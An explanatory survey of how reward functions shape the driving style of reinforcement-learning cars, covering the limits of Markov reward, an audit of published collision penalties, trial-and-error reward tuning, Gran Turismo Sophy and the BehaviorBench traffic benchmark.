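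The result on attitudes to risk matters more for comfort than for crashes, because a designer who fears crashes can raise C. For a passenger who gets carsick, one style might cause 20 units of discomfort on every drive, while another causes 10 on nine drives out of ten and 100 on the tenth, an average of 19. The second style scores better under a reward that adds up discomfort, but the passenger prefers the first because only the 100-unit drive makes them sick. The usual way to express such a dislike of risk is to apply a curved function to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward on single steps has a total equal to such a function of the original total in every environment.

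If a hundred units of discomfort come from many small jolts, a steeper penalty for each jolt won't help. The passenger needs a car that drives more gently after a rough stretch, and a policy based only on the present situation can't do that. Similarly, human drivers who are running late take gaps they would refuse if they were early. The fix is to add a running total of discomfort, or the minutes left before an appointment, to the state so that the reward can depend on it.

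### Consistency over a whole drive

A style can also be a pattern across several decisions. Suppose a designer would accept a car that is bold at both of two junctions, or timid at both, but not one that switches, since passengers like to know what to expect. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward on single steps makes exactly those policies optimal. This is essentially one of their examples. Suppose also that the first turn doesn't affect the second. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, they must earn the same total, and no other policy can earn more. If boldness earned more than timidity at the first junction, the timid driver could earn a higher total by being bold there, so timidity at both junctions wouldn't be optimal. If timidity earned more, the same would be true of the bold driver.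 The same reasoning applies at the second junction. Bold and timid turns must therefore earn the same at each junction, so a car that switches earns as much as the other two.

Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as they all score higher than the rest. "At most one bold turn per drive" meets this standard, because a small penalty for each bold turn ranks drives with none above drives with one, and drives with one above drives with two. Training would still push the car towards making no bold turns. In worlds with a few states and actions, Abel and colleagues drew random lists of acceptable policies and used an algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. Under nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward, and the share of lists that had one fell as the policies on a list became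 less alike.

This limit rarely matters, because a designer normally wants one style, and a list of one is easy to reward. If the designer wants consistency, the state can record what the car did at the first junction. A more serious problem, shown in the same work, is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The left turn had a milder version of this problem, because C had to be higher in rush hour for the car to refuse the same risk.

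### What the car could have done

A driver who takes a blind bend too fast and meets nobody does no harm, but can still be faulted because they couldn't have stopped if someone had been there. Skalse and Abate call instructions about what is possible "modal", and give the example of a robot that must always be able to return to its starting point. An ordinary reward can replace a modal instruction in any given environment, but no single reward can do so across all environments unless the instruction doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

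Tailgating is an everyday example of a modal property, one that depends on what could happen. The following-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns "could stop if the car ahead braked hard" into a distance in metres, which a reward can use, by assuming how well each car brakes. On ice that distance may not be enough to stop, so the state has to include the grip of the road. Yielding at a stop line is also modal, but Sisask and colleagues have found no such formula for it.

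### Who gives way

Aggression also depends on the other driver. Two cars that reach a merge together can face what game theorists call a game of chicken. In this example, each car loses 1 unit of reward per second of delay. If only one yields, it loses 4 seconds and the other loses none. If both yield, they hesitate and lose 3 seconds each. If both push through, they have a 1% chance of a collision with C = 10,000, which lowers each car's expected reward by 100.

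| | Other car yields | Other car pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This car yields** | −3, −3 | −4, 0 |
| **This car pushes** | 0, −4 | −100, −100 |

The first number in each cell is this car's reward, and the second is the other car's. This car does best by pushing if the other yields (0 rather than −3) and by yielding if the other pushes (−4 rather than −100). So there are two stable outcomes, each with one aggressive car and one timid car, even though both cars have the same reward function.

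If the other car pushes with probability p, the average penalty is 100p for pushing and 3 + p for yielding, so this car should push whenever p is below 1 in 33. It therefore learns to push if it trains among drivers who nearly always yield, and to yield if it trains among drivers who push one time in ten. Raising the collision penalty tenfold moves the threshold to 1 in 333, but both stable outcomes remain. A reward that weights both drivers' time equally doesn't determine which car should yield either. The two cars lose 4 seconds between them when exactly one yields and 6 when both do, so the reward is higher when only one yields, but it is the same whichever car that is.

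Randomising between pushing and yielding doesn't solve the problem. At p = 1 in 33, always pushing and always yielding earn the same, so a reward can't make the 1-in-33 mixture strictly better than both. Watching the other car for a moment helps, because a car that is already slowing will probably yield. But the other car may be watching too. In that case, a car that speeds up early and looks committed goes first, so the aggressive style has an advantage.

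People settle most such encounters with priority rules. Suppose the reward subtracts 5 for pushing through without priority. For the car without priority, pushing now gives −5 or −105 and yielding gives −3 or −4, so it always yields and the other car goes. This requires a reward term that refers to priority, which the cars in Tartu lacked. They never collided at the stop lines, but the car on the main road often gave way, as one would expect if the policies had learned that one car must yield but not which one. Of the limits here, this one seems the most likely to trouble a designer, because it arises with two cars, an ordinary reward and no unusual preferences.

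### The reward hypothesis

Against all this stands a well-known defence of scalar reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when that is true. They start from someone's preferences between drives, and between gambles over drives, and prove that a reward on single steps can represent them if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

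- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one drive is best, another worst and a third in between, then at some odds a gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the third.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same first step in front of two drives keeps their order and only scales the difference between them by a discount.

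Each of the troublesome styles violates an axiom. Limits on averages violate independence, as in the motorway example. A strict ranking of safety over progress violates continuity, since no chance of a crash, however small, would be worth a faster drive. The consistent driver and the carsick passenger violate the fifth axiom, because what should come next depends on what came before. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms alone guarantee a reward, though it may depend on the whole drive so far. Abel and colleagues doubt that a program could learn from such a reward in general, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. This worry seems overdone for driving style, since a clock, a count of jolts and a record of the last turn would cover the cases above.

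Completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared, is harder to repair. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single-number reward can't represent goals that can't be compared, and saving a passenger ten seconds and not frightening a cyclist may be two such goals. The car still has to do something at the junction, so the designer ends up setting a trade-off between them, whether or not anyone holds the preference it implies.

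The five axioms apply to one party's preferences, with other drivers counted as part of the environment, so two merging cars can both satisfy all five and still have to settle which one yields. The axioms also don't specify the reward. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing one, but it needs the designer's preferences as input. For the left turn, the designer would have to know how high the chance of a collision must be before they would rather wait ten seconds, and few people have a firm view on whether it should be one in a million or one in ten million.

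## An audit of published driving rewards

Designers have to set a collision penalty even if they have no firm view on how much crash risk to accept. Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk the penalties in published research imply. They gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors to reconstruct each reward in full. Only one of the ten papers had included its full reward, discount factor, time-step length and the conditions that end a drive. All 19 publications are academic research from 2020 or earlier, so the audit doesn't provide direct evidence about commercial systems.

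The audit consists of eight checks:

1. Unsafe shaping: does the reward pay for behaviour thought to help, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same?
2. Preference order: where people agree that one drive is better than another, does the reward rank them the same way?
3. Risk tolerance: at what crash rate does the reward rate driving and staying parked equally, and would people accept that rate?
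4. Loopholes: do trained cars misbehave in a way that the reward encourages?
5. Missing attributes: does the reward leave out an outcome that people care about?
6. Redundant attributes: do two terms count the same outcome?
7. Trial and error: did the designers adjust the reward until the trained car drove well?
8. Incomplete description: does the publication omit part of the problem, such as the length of a time step?

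A reward that fails any of the first five is faulty, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. In their 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues had counted missing attributes as a warning too.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate the returns for nine of the ten rewards, because the tenth belonged to a task in which collisions seem impossible.

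| Task | Parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Town driving (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a motion planner (2020) | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Town driving from camera images (2020) | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout (2019) | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Highway (2019) | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Racing game (2018) | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
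| Turning at a junction (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through crowds (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

Seven of the nine rate the crash above staying parked, although one of the seven was for a video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. (For the crowd-driving reward, the published appendix prints −516 for the crash, but the formula gives −2,342, which is also the figure that fits the rest of the calculation.)

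The usual cause is a progress term that accumulates at every step and soon far exceeds the collision penalty. Under the 2018 town reward, a car at 60 km/h gains 60 every tenth of a second and loses 100 for hitting another vehicle, which it makes up in less than a fifth of a second at that speed. The 2017 reward gives 1 per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

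These cars still have a reason not to crash, because every reward in the table gives the most to a car that arrives. But seven of the rewards give a car no reason to refuse a trip, as people sometimes do in a snowstorm. They can also produce strange behaviour when the road is blocked. The C = 5,000 car behind the fallen tree would have waited 83 minutes before a collision became the better option. Under the roundabout reward, which subtracts 1 a second for time and 10 for a collision, the wait would be about ten seconds.

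### The indifference point

The third check measures how much crash risk a reward accepts. Let p be the probability that a drive succeeds, and suppose that every failed drive ends in a crash halfway. The reward rates driving and staying parked as equally good when

parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash.

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful drive scores 100, and a crash halfway scores 50 minus the collision penalty. With a penalty of 150, the crash scores −100, and the equation becomes

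0 = 100p − 100(1 − p),

so p is one half. At that point the car completes one drive for every crash. On a 10 km route, it covers 10 km on the successful drive and 5 km on the other, which makes one crash every 15 km. If it crashes any less often than that, the reward favours driving over staying at home.

In general there are p ÷ (1 − p) successful drives for each crash, so the distance per crash is

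(p ÷ (1 − p) + ½) × route length.

With a penalty C on this route, p ÷ (1 − p) is (C − 50) ÷ 100, and the break-even distance between crashes simplifies to C ÷ 10 kilometres, because the car earns 10 points per kilometre and must earn back the penalty. A designer who wants no more than one crash per 500,000 km therefore needs a penalty of 5 million points, which is 50,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

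Only the last two rewards in the table have an indifference point, because the other seven score even a guaranteed crash above staying parked. That point is one crash every 1.02 km for the crowd-driving reward and one every 0.11 km for the junction reward. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. These drivers would crash roughly once every 2,000 km, and even the strictest of the nine rewards allows crashes 2,000 times as often.

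Human crash rates are hard to compare with results on some of these tasks because they average over every kind of road, including empty motorways, whereas the junction task consists of about 20 metres of turning through traffic. But even counted by the turn, its reward favours driving over staying parked when one attempt in six ends in a crash. The result also depends on the time limit, because a parked car loses points until time runs out. The figures above assume the study's 20-second limit. With the 60-second limit it used for junctions with blocked views, the parked car would score −3, and a car that crashed about every 50 metres would score roughly the same.

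The junction reward subtracts 0.01 for every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and it adds 1 for getting across. Waiting ten seconds for a safer gap therefore loses 0.5, while a crash loses 11, including the lost 1 for getting across. Ignoring discounting, the best policy takes a gap rather than wait ten seconds for a safer one if doing so adds less than a 4.5% chance of a crash. In the earlier left-turn example, where each second of delay subtracted 1, this would correspond to a C of 220. Most passengers would call the resulting car reckless, although the reward has no term for aggression.

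### The case for low penalties

The reason to keep the penalty low is that a heavy one can teach a beginner to stay parked, as described earlier. With a penalty of 5 million points, a beginner that crashes every kilometre loses that much for every 10 points it earns.

Knox and colleagues reply that this argument makes the right penalty depend on how well the car currently drives. They say the true reward describes the task, which doesn't change as the car improves. The full penalty therefore belongs in the true reward, and the lower penalties they suggest for early training count as temporary shaping. Alternatively, training could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

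This is a good way to specify the reward, but it was untested as a training method, and the paper lists a demonstration as future work. Raising the penalty gradually also doesn't solve the variance problem, because in the last stage of training the agent still has to learn from a 5-million-point penalty that almost never occurs.

### Shaping and missing terms

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used reward shaping, and another two arguably did. Many of the shaping terms directly concern driving style. One penalised a car for hesitating at a stop sign when it had the right of way, another rewarded it for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and a third rewarded overtaking. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward for outcomes. Only two acknowledged using it. One was the racing study, whose authors noticed that their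 car stuck to the centre of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line.

The highway reward from the table also shows why an incomplete description matters. It gives up to 1 for speed at each time step and subtracts 10 once for a collision. If there are 30 steps a second, as Knox and colleagues assumed, a collision cancels out the reward for a third of a second of fast driving. At one step a second, it would cancel out ten seconds' worth. The highway study's lead author did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time, so nobody can tell how bold a driver the reward describes.

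All ten rewards also lacked at least one attribute from a list drawn up by Knox and colleagues, which includes fuel, wear on the car, obeying the law, passenger experience and effects on other people. Adding the missing terms would require defining those attributes, and Knox and colleagues ran into trouble with each of the three they tried to define.

Progress looked the easiest. They considered paying, at each step, the fraction

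(distance left before the step − distance left after it) ÷ length of the route,

which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. But it would give half marks to the taxi that always stops halfway, whose passengers may be worse off than at home. How much worse depends on the errand. Someone on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may just want a snack, and the car has no way to know unless the passenger tells it.

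To reward obeying the law, they considered using the legal penalties for breaking it. These penalties are hard to price, and they leave out the cost to police and courts. If the designer adds that cost, the collision term may already include some of it. Someone would also have to encode each region's traffic laws and penalties.

Passenger experience is the attribute closest to style. A collision term doesn't measure the fright a passenger feels when the car brakes late but safely. Passengers could rate each trip, but self-reports are biased and people tire of surveys. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again. This avoids self-reports, but the signal may come a week later and covers a whole trip, so it does little to identify which of several hundred braking decisions was at fault.

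### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, looked at the result and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may be why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed and fixed them.

Knox and colleagues object that a tuned reward may suit only the training method used while tuning it. They allow designers to tune shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward, and to change the true reward if watching the car changes their minds about what good driving is. The second exception could cover much of the work on driving style, because people often can't say how timid is too timid until they have watched a car hesitate.

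For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They also studied the practice in experiments, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. A learner scores a point for every step on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The designer's reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

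Researchers trained learners on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the learners did at the actual task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the policy, gave a correlation of 0.11. When they compared four training algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. If driving rewards behave at all similarly, a collision weight that produces a pleasantly assertive car in one laboratory may produce a different driving style in another that trains differently.

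Next, 30 practitioners, most of them PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried about four rewards each. Nearly all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. Booth and colleagues counted a person's chosen reward as overfitted if a reward that person had discarded did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. By that measure, 15 of the 22 people they could assess (68%) had overfitted. The participants had little reason to avoid this because a cash bonus depended only on how well their own combination performed.

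A second result is that 53% of the participants submitted a reward that was wrong for the task itself. Even a perfect learner would have fallen short of the best score in some layouts of food and water. This happened mainly because people rated how good each situation seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which seemed fairly good. The policy that earned the most reward was then to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step.

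Someone designing a driving reward could make the same mistake at the left turn. A stationary car at a junction seems fairly safe, so the designer might give it 0.01 for each tenth of a second. Waiting ten minutes would then add up to 60, and if arriving gives 50 and ends the drive, the policy with the highest reward is never to turn. The experiment covers only one toy task, but that task had a known correct score to check each reward against, which driving style lacks.

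### Rewards since the audit

Later reviews describe many of the same habits. Of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues covered in 2024, thirteen simply added their terms together and nine more used weights tuned by hand. Nine left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) treats their review as confirmation of the audit, but the review includes at least five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely.

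Broader surveys reach similar conclusions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a weighted sum as the typical form of reward and warns that too many terms make tuning harder and give the learner conflicting signals. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 studies that use the CARLA simulator and lists sparse rewards and limited variety of behaviour among the field's persistent problems.

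Nobody seems to have repeated the indifference-point calculation on a large set of newer rewards, but it is easy to do for one. In the 2026 reward from Tartu, at the highest collision weight, a collision at 10 m/s cancels about forty seconds of driving at the speed limit. At 50 km/h that is about 550 metres, so a car that goes farther than that between such collisions scores higher by driving than by staying parked. But the Tartu cars had no collisions in the 63 stop-line scenes. A policy can be much safer than its reward requires because avoiding a crash still increases the reward, so an indifference point can't predict how often a trained car will crash.

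The training process has changed more. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many systems now learn first by imitating human drivers and then improve through reinforcement learning. Imitation supplies the competent starting policy that Knox and colleagues wanted, and weakens the case for a low collision penalty. The rewards for reinforcement learning are often benchmark scores that combine collisions, time to collision, comfort and progress. Yang and colleagues report that designers usually tune the weights by hand when they combine several rewards, and don't always publish the rules by which one term can cancel the others. They add that fixed rules often miss whether a car gave way at the right moment.

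A benchmark score can pass the second check and still do badly on the third. Suppose a crash scores 0, a perfect drive scores 1, and a parked car scores 0.3 for smoothness and safe distance. The indifference point is then p = 0.3, so driving has a higher expected score than staying parked even if two drives in three end in a crash and the rest are perfect.

Researchers have also begun to automate the trial and error. Language models write a reward as code, train a policy on it, and revise the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six of these methods on simulated robots, though not on cars. Later rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language models mainly adjusted the coefficients. Other tools, such as the alignment score in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in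 Two Acts* (2026), help people who tune the weights themselves.

Two of the researchers also watched recordings of the robots and judged whether each had completed its task and whether it had moved naturally while doing so. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that anyone who tunes a driving-style reward by watching the car may be tuning it to one person's taste.

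## Simulation experiments with hand-written style rewards

One of the fullest accounts of tuning a driving style comes from a video game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Gran Turismo Sophy, a policy Sony trained to race in Gran Turismo Sport, came to beat four of the world's best players. A racing driver has to take risks to win, but stewards, who referee races, punish drivers who put others at risk. Jalopnik's *Sony Trained An AI To Be So Good At Gran Turismo* quotes Peter Wurman, who led the project, on how hard it was to teach sportsmanship "without being overly aggressive or overly timid in the face of competitors".

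### Sophy's reward

Sophy steers and either accelerates or brakes ten times a second. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, which the team tuned by hand:

- Course progress: metres gained along the centre line of the track, or nothing while the car is off course.
- Off-course penalty: grows with speed.
- Wall penalty: grows with the time in contact and the square of the speed.
- Tyre-slip penalty: for sliding, which makes the car harder to control.
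- Passing bonus: metres gained on each nearby opponent, which becomes a penalty when the opponent gains.
- Any-collision penalty: a fixed amount for touching another car.
- Rear-end penalty: for hitting a car in front, growing with the square of the difference in speed.
- Unsporting-collision penalty: a further fixed amount for hitting someone from behind or from the side on a straight, or for a collision in a bend unless the other car ran into the back of Sophy.

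The weights differed between the three tracks. The team applied the unsporting-collision penalty only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the Le Mans race, and left out the tyre-slip penalty there.

The first four terms are enough to teach a car to drive fast alone, but with other cars on the track, Sophy learned to stay behind a fast opponent instead of passing. To illustrate why with invented numbers, a car at 60 m/s earns 60 points a second for progress, whether it is first or last. Moving from 10 metres behind a rival to 10 metres in front earns an extra 20 points, once. If the car spins off in a failed attempt and loses ten seconds, it misses out on 600 points, so passing isn't worth it when the risk of a spin is above 1 in 30.

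The passing bonus fixed this. It applies to opponents between 20 metres behind Sophy and 40 metres in front. Losing ground subtracts as much as gaining it adds, so the car can't build up reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same rival. The bonus also gives Sophy a reason to defend its position.

But the bonus made Sophy overeager in a different way. It takes the first opportunity to pass on a straight, even if that leaves the rival enough road to pass it back. It also fights to pass an opponent who is about to slow down for a penalty, when a human might wait. J. Christian Gerdes, one of the referees in Nature's *Peer Review File*, noticed that three Sophys in one race ran close together and fell back from the other cars. He blamed the passing reward's short time horizon, since an experienced racer would often follow for a while rather than fight over seventh place. In the final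 version of Sophy, a reward ten seconds away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one.

### Modelling blame

Racing rules tolerate a little accidental contact. They forbid several other kinds, but the wording is ambiguous, and stewards also consider context, such as how the contact affects the cars over the next few seconds. Sophy receives a signal from the game when two cars touch, but the signal doesn't indicate whether a steward would penalise anyone.

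Wurman and colleagues tried to fill this gap with formulas that analysed each collision and immediately assigned a penalty. As their model of blame became more accurate, the resulting policies became worse, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too aggressive.

The researchers don't explain this result, but a plausible reason is that the reward penalizes only blameworthy contact. If a nudge can gain a place, the car will learn to use nudges that the formula doesn't count as blameworthy, including any that a steward would penalize.

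For the final races, the team penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever was at fault, and added the extra penalties for contact that was probably unacceptable. This is plainly wrong as a definition of fair racing, since Sophy loses reward even when someone else drives into it. It still produced the driving that the judges preferred, presumably because a car that loses reward for all contact tends to avoid situations where fault is hard to judge.

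The penalty could also be too strong. At Sarthe, simply increasing the any-collision penalty made Sophy very timid, so the team added the term for unsporting collisions there. In their published replies to Nature's referees, the researchers say that an agent penalised too heavily for collisions becomes afraid to pass and leaves its racing line to get out of opponents' way. The result at Sarthe suggests that the reward was missing a term, although the team doesn't report a search of the weights thorough enough to prove it.

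Another referee thought the paper's discussion of etiquette only meant that certain collisions weren't allowed, and suggested cutting it. The researchers disagreed, because what counts as an allowed collision is imprecise and depends on context. They had used some proxy measures that roughly tracked good sportsmanship and had asked skilled drivers at the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, for their impressions, but they conceded that the criteria were still subjective. A later project learned Gran Turismo rewards from preferences instead.

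### Opponents change the style

Four Sophys first raced four human champions on 2 July 2021, and the humans won by 86 points to 70. Sophy was faster than top players when driving alone, but its developers concluded that it had been timid around other cars. At Sarthe, it once slowed down and moved over to let a human through. The Sophys won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52. In that day's race at Sarthe, they received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings.

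Between the races the team had enlarged the network, improved the training scenarios and the set of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards, so it's impossible to tell from the two scores which change mattered. In separate, more informative tests, the researchers retrained Sophy with one thing altered and ran ten races at Sarthe between a team using the altered policy and a team of October Sophys. They counted points and "questionable collisions", a rough guide to likely penalties.

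Removing parts of the collision penalty made Sophy notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged the resulting policies much too unsportsmanlike. In another test, the team kept the reward the same and changed the opponents. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's relatively slow built-in drivers, and it lost its competitive edge when it trained against an aggressive opponent.

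So the same reward terms and weights produced acceptable racing or excessive aggression, depending on the opponents the car trained against. This is roughly what the game of chicken predicts, where a car learns to push when other drivers yield, and vice versa. Wurman and colleagues don't give that explanation, and a slow opponent isn't quite the same as a yielding one. Still, a designer can't tell what driving style a set of reward weights will produce without knowing which other drivers the car will train with.

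Racing only against copies of itself didn't work for Sophy either. A human may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and a policy that hasn't encountered this in training hits the human's car from behind and gets the penalty. The researchers point out that in chess and Go, a player's mistake never causes the opponent to be penalized. They trained the final version against both older versions of Sophy and built-in drivers.

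People also chose the style after training. Successive versions of a trained policy differed slightly in how well they passed or handled a tight bend. The team saved thousands of versions, filtered them by lap time and collisions, and had a committee study rankings, plots and videos of the best. Test drivers then raced against the finalists and reported their impressions. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team tried many variations of the reward to find a policy that the test drivers would accept and that didn't lose too many places. In the October race, Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

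One referee thought the human guidance made the achievement less impressive. The researchers replied that they needed human judgment because nobody had defined sportsmanship precisely, and that this was one of the lessons of the project. The reply seems right, but it limits what we can learn about rewards from Sophy, because the reward only narrowed the choice to some promising policies and people picked among them by watching.

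### Policies that take the weights as an input

Each attempt at a style was slow, since training Sophy to drive in traffic took 7 to 12 days on about 20 PlayStations. A reward-conditioned policy avoids repeating the training for every style:

1. The designer writes a reward with adjustable weights and chooses a range for each weight.
2. At the start of each simulated drive, the program draws a set of weights at random from those ranges.
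3. The policy receives the weights as extra inputs, alongside the description of the traffic.
4. The program calculates the reward using the same weights, and the training algorithm updates the policy as usual.
5. After training, the designer fixes the weights at the values for the desired style, and can change them later without retraining.

The policy is trained to maximize average return over random drives and random weights. At the left turn, for example, the program might draw a collision penalty of 5,000 on one drive and 20,000 on another. For the same gap, the policy would learn to go under the lower penalty and wait under the higher one.

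Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used this method on a very large scale in 2025 for a system called GigaFlow. The cars all share one policy, but each has its own reward weights, so every car learns among drivers with different styles. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, GigaFlow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres. A driver who crashed once every 500,000 km would have 3,200 crashes over that distance, so training on this scale partly answers the objection that a learner sees too few accidents.

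Distelzweig and colleagues credit GigaFlow with robust driving in varied traffic, which training against identical copies had failed to produce. Its drawbacks, they say, are that it needs a lot of computing and that someone must choose the ranges from which the program draws the reward weights. The second drawback matters more for style. The designer no longer has to find one right set of weights before training, but still has to decide which sets to include and, after training, which of them produces, say, a confident but considerate driver.

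### Sony's distance margins

In July 2026, Capobianco and colleagues published a version of Sophy whose aggression can be adjusted through the two distance margins described earlier. During training, the program drew both margins at random for each race and gave every car the same pair.

The experiments tested the result in four-lap races between five cars of the same model, averaging over 50 models. Two of the cars had the margins being tested and started either at the back or at the front. With small sideways margins, the pair at the back gained more places and won more often, while the pair at the front lost fewer places because they blocked more. Collisions increased in both positions. With large margins, the cars overtook less and backed away when a rival approached.

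Turning the control one way therefore reliably produces bolder racing, but how boldly a car drives at a given setting may still depend on the other cars. Since every car in a training race had the same margins, the policy learned its boldest setting among equally bold rivals and its most timid setting among equally timid ones. The test races mixed margins to some extent, but the researchers don't separate the effect of a car's own setting from the effect of its opponents' settings.

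Capobianco and colleagues compared a single adjustable policy with specialists trained for each of five fighting styles in a different game, the combat adventure Horizon Forbidden West. The specialists followed the requested style more closely in three cases, equally closely in one and less closely in one. In two of the five styles, they won far fewer fights than the adjustable policy, 71% against 99% and 65% against 96%. The researchers suggest that practising other styles helps the adjustable policy explore the game and learn how it works.

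### Aggressive, normal and cautious settings

BehaviorBench, the benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues released in May 2026, uses a reward-conditioned policy to create traffic with different styles. These are the main settings:

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight on leaving the road | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
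| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Minimum time to collision (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |

The reward formula gives 1 for reaching the goal. A collision subtracts the collision weight plus a tenth of the speed, which at 10 m/s comes to 4 for the normal and cautious cars and 1.3 for the aggressive one. Each tenth of a second spent below the minimum time to collision with the car ahead subtracts 0.1, or 1 per second. For the cautious car, whose minimum is eight seconds, one second of following too closely cancels the reward for arriving. Four such seconds subtract as much as a crash at 10 m/s, while standing still subtracts almost nothing.

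A driver needs about 17 seconds to move from 40 metres to 5 metres behind a stationary car without breaking the cautious car's eight-second minimum, compared with about 6 seconds under the normal car's three-second minimum. The cautious car's extreme patience probably comes from the eight-second minimum and its low speed limit, since its collision weight is the same as the normal car's.

Distelzweig and colleagues also changed the normal car's settings one at a time, with a rule-based model driving the other cars. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the minimum time to collision raised it to 4.8%, and increased the average speed by 0.74 m/s, compared with 0.21 m/s for the change in collision weight. Cutting the weight on lane alignment to about a fiftieth had no clear effect, apparently because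 the other terms already kept the car aligned with its lane.

Most of the controls mainly affected their intended target, but some had side effects. Halving the speed limit raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 4.83 per scene, presumably because the car kept braking to stay under the limit. Removing the comfort penalty made the car drive faster.

### Trouble in cautious traffic

BehaviorBench puts a planner, meaning any program that drives the car under test, among traffic of each style. Distelzweig and colleagues tested five planners. One simply follows its lane and keeps its distance. PDM, also rule-based, compares 15 variants of that behaviour and picks the best, and SMART imitates recorded human drivers. PPO learned by self-play from a simple reward, and the fifth is a hybrid of PDM and PPO. These are their scores out of 100 in the 1,000 scenes with the most interaction, where a planner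 gets nothing for a scene in which it causes a crash, leaves the road or fails to arrive:

| Planner | Aggressive traffic | Normal traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 11.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| PDM | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
| SMART | 23.7 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
| Hybrid | 53.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 |

Every planner scored highest among aggressive drivers and lowest among cautious ones. The order was the same in a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. The benchmark also has other kinds of traffic, including recorded human drivers who don't react to the planner. With these included, cautious traffic still gave the lowest score in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was PPO in the interactive scenes, which scored lower among the recorded drivers.

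Distelzweig and colleagues explain why two of the planners did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. PDM can't change lanes or negotiate, so cars that stop to yield block it. It reached its goal in 21% of the interactive scenes in aggressive traffic but only 9% in cautious traffic. SMART caused a collision in 18% of scenes among aggressive drivers and 36% among cautious ones. The researchers suspect that what it had learned about interaction is a poor fit for drivers who yield.

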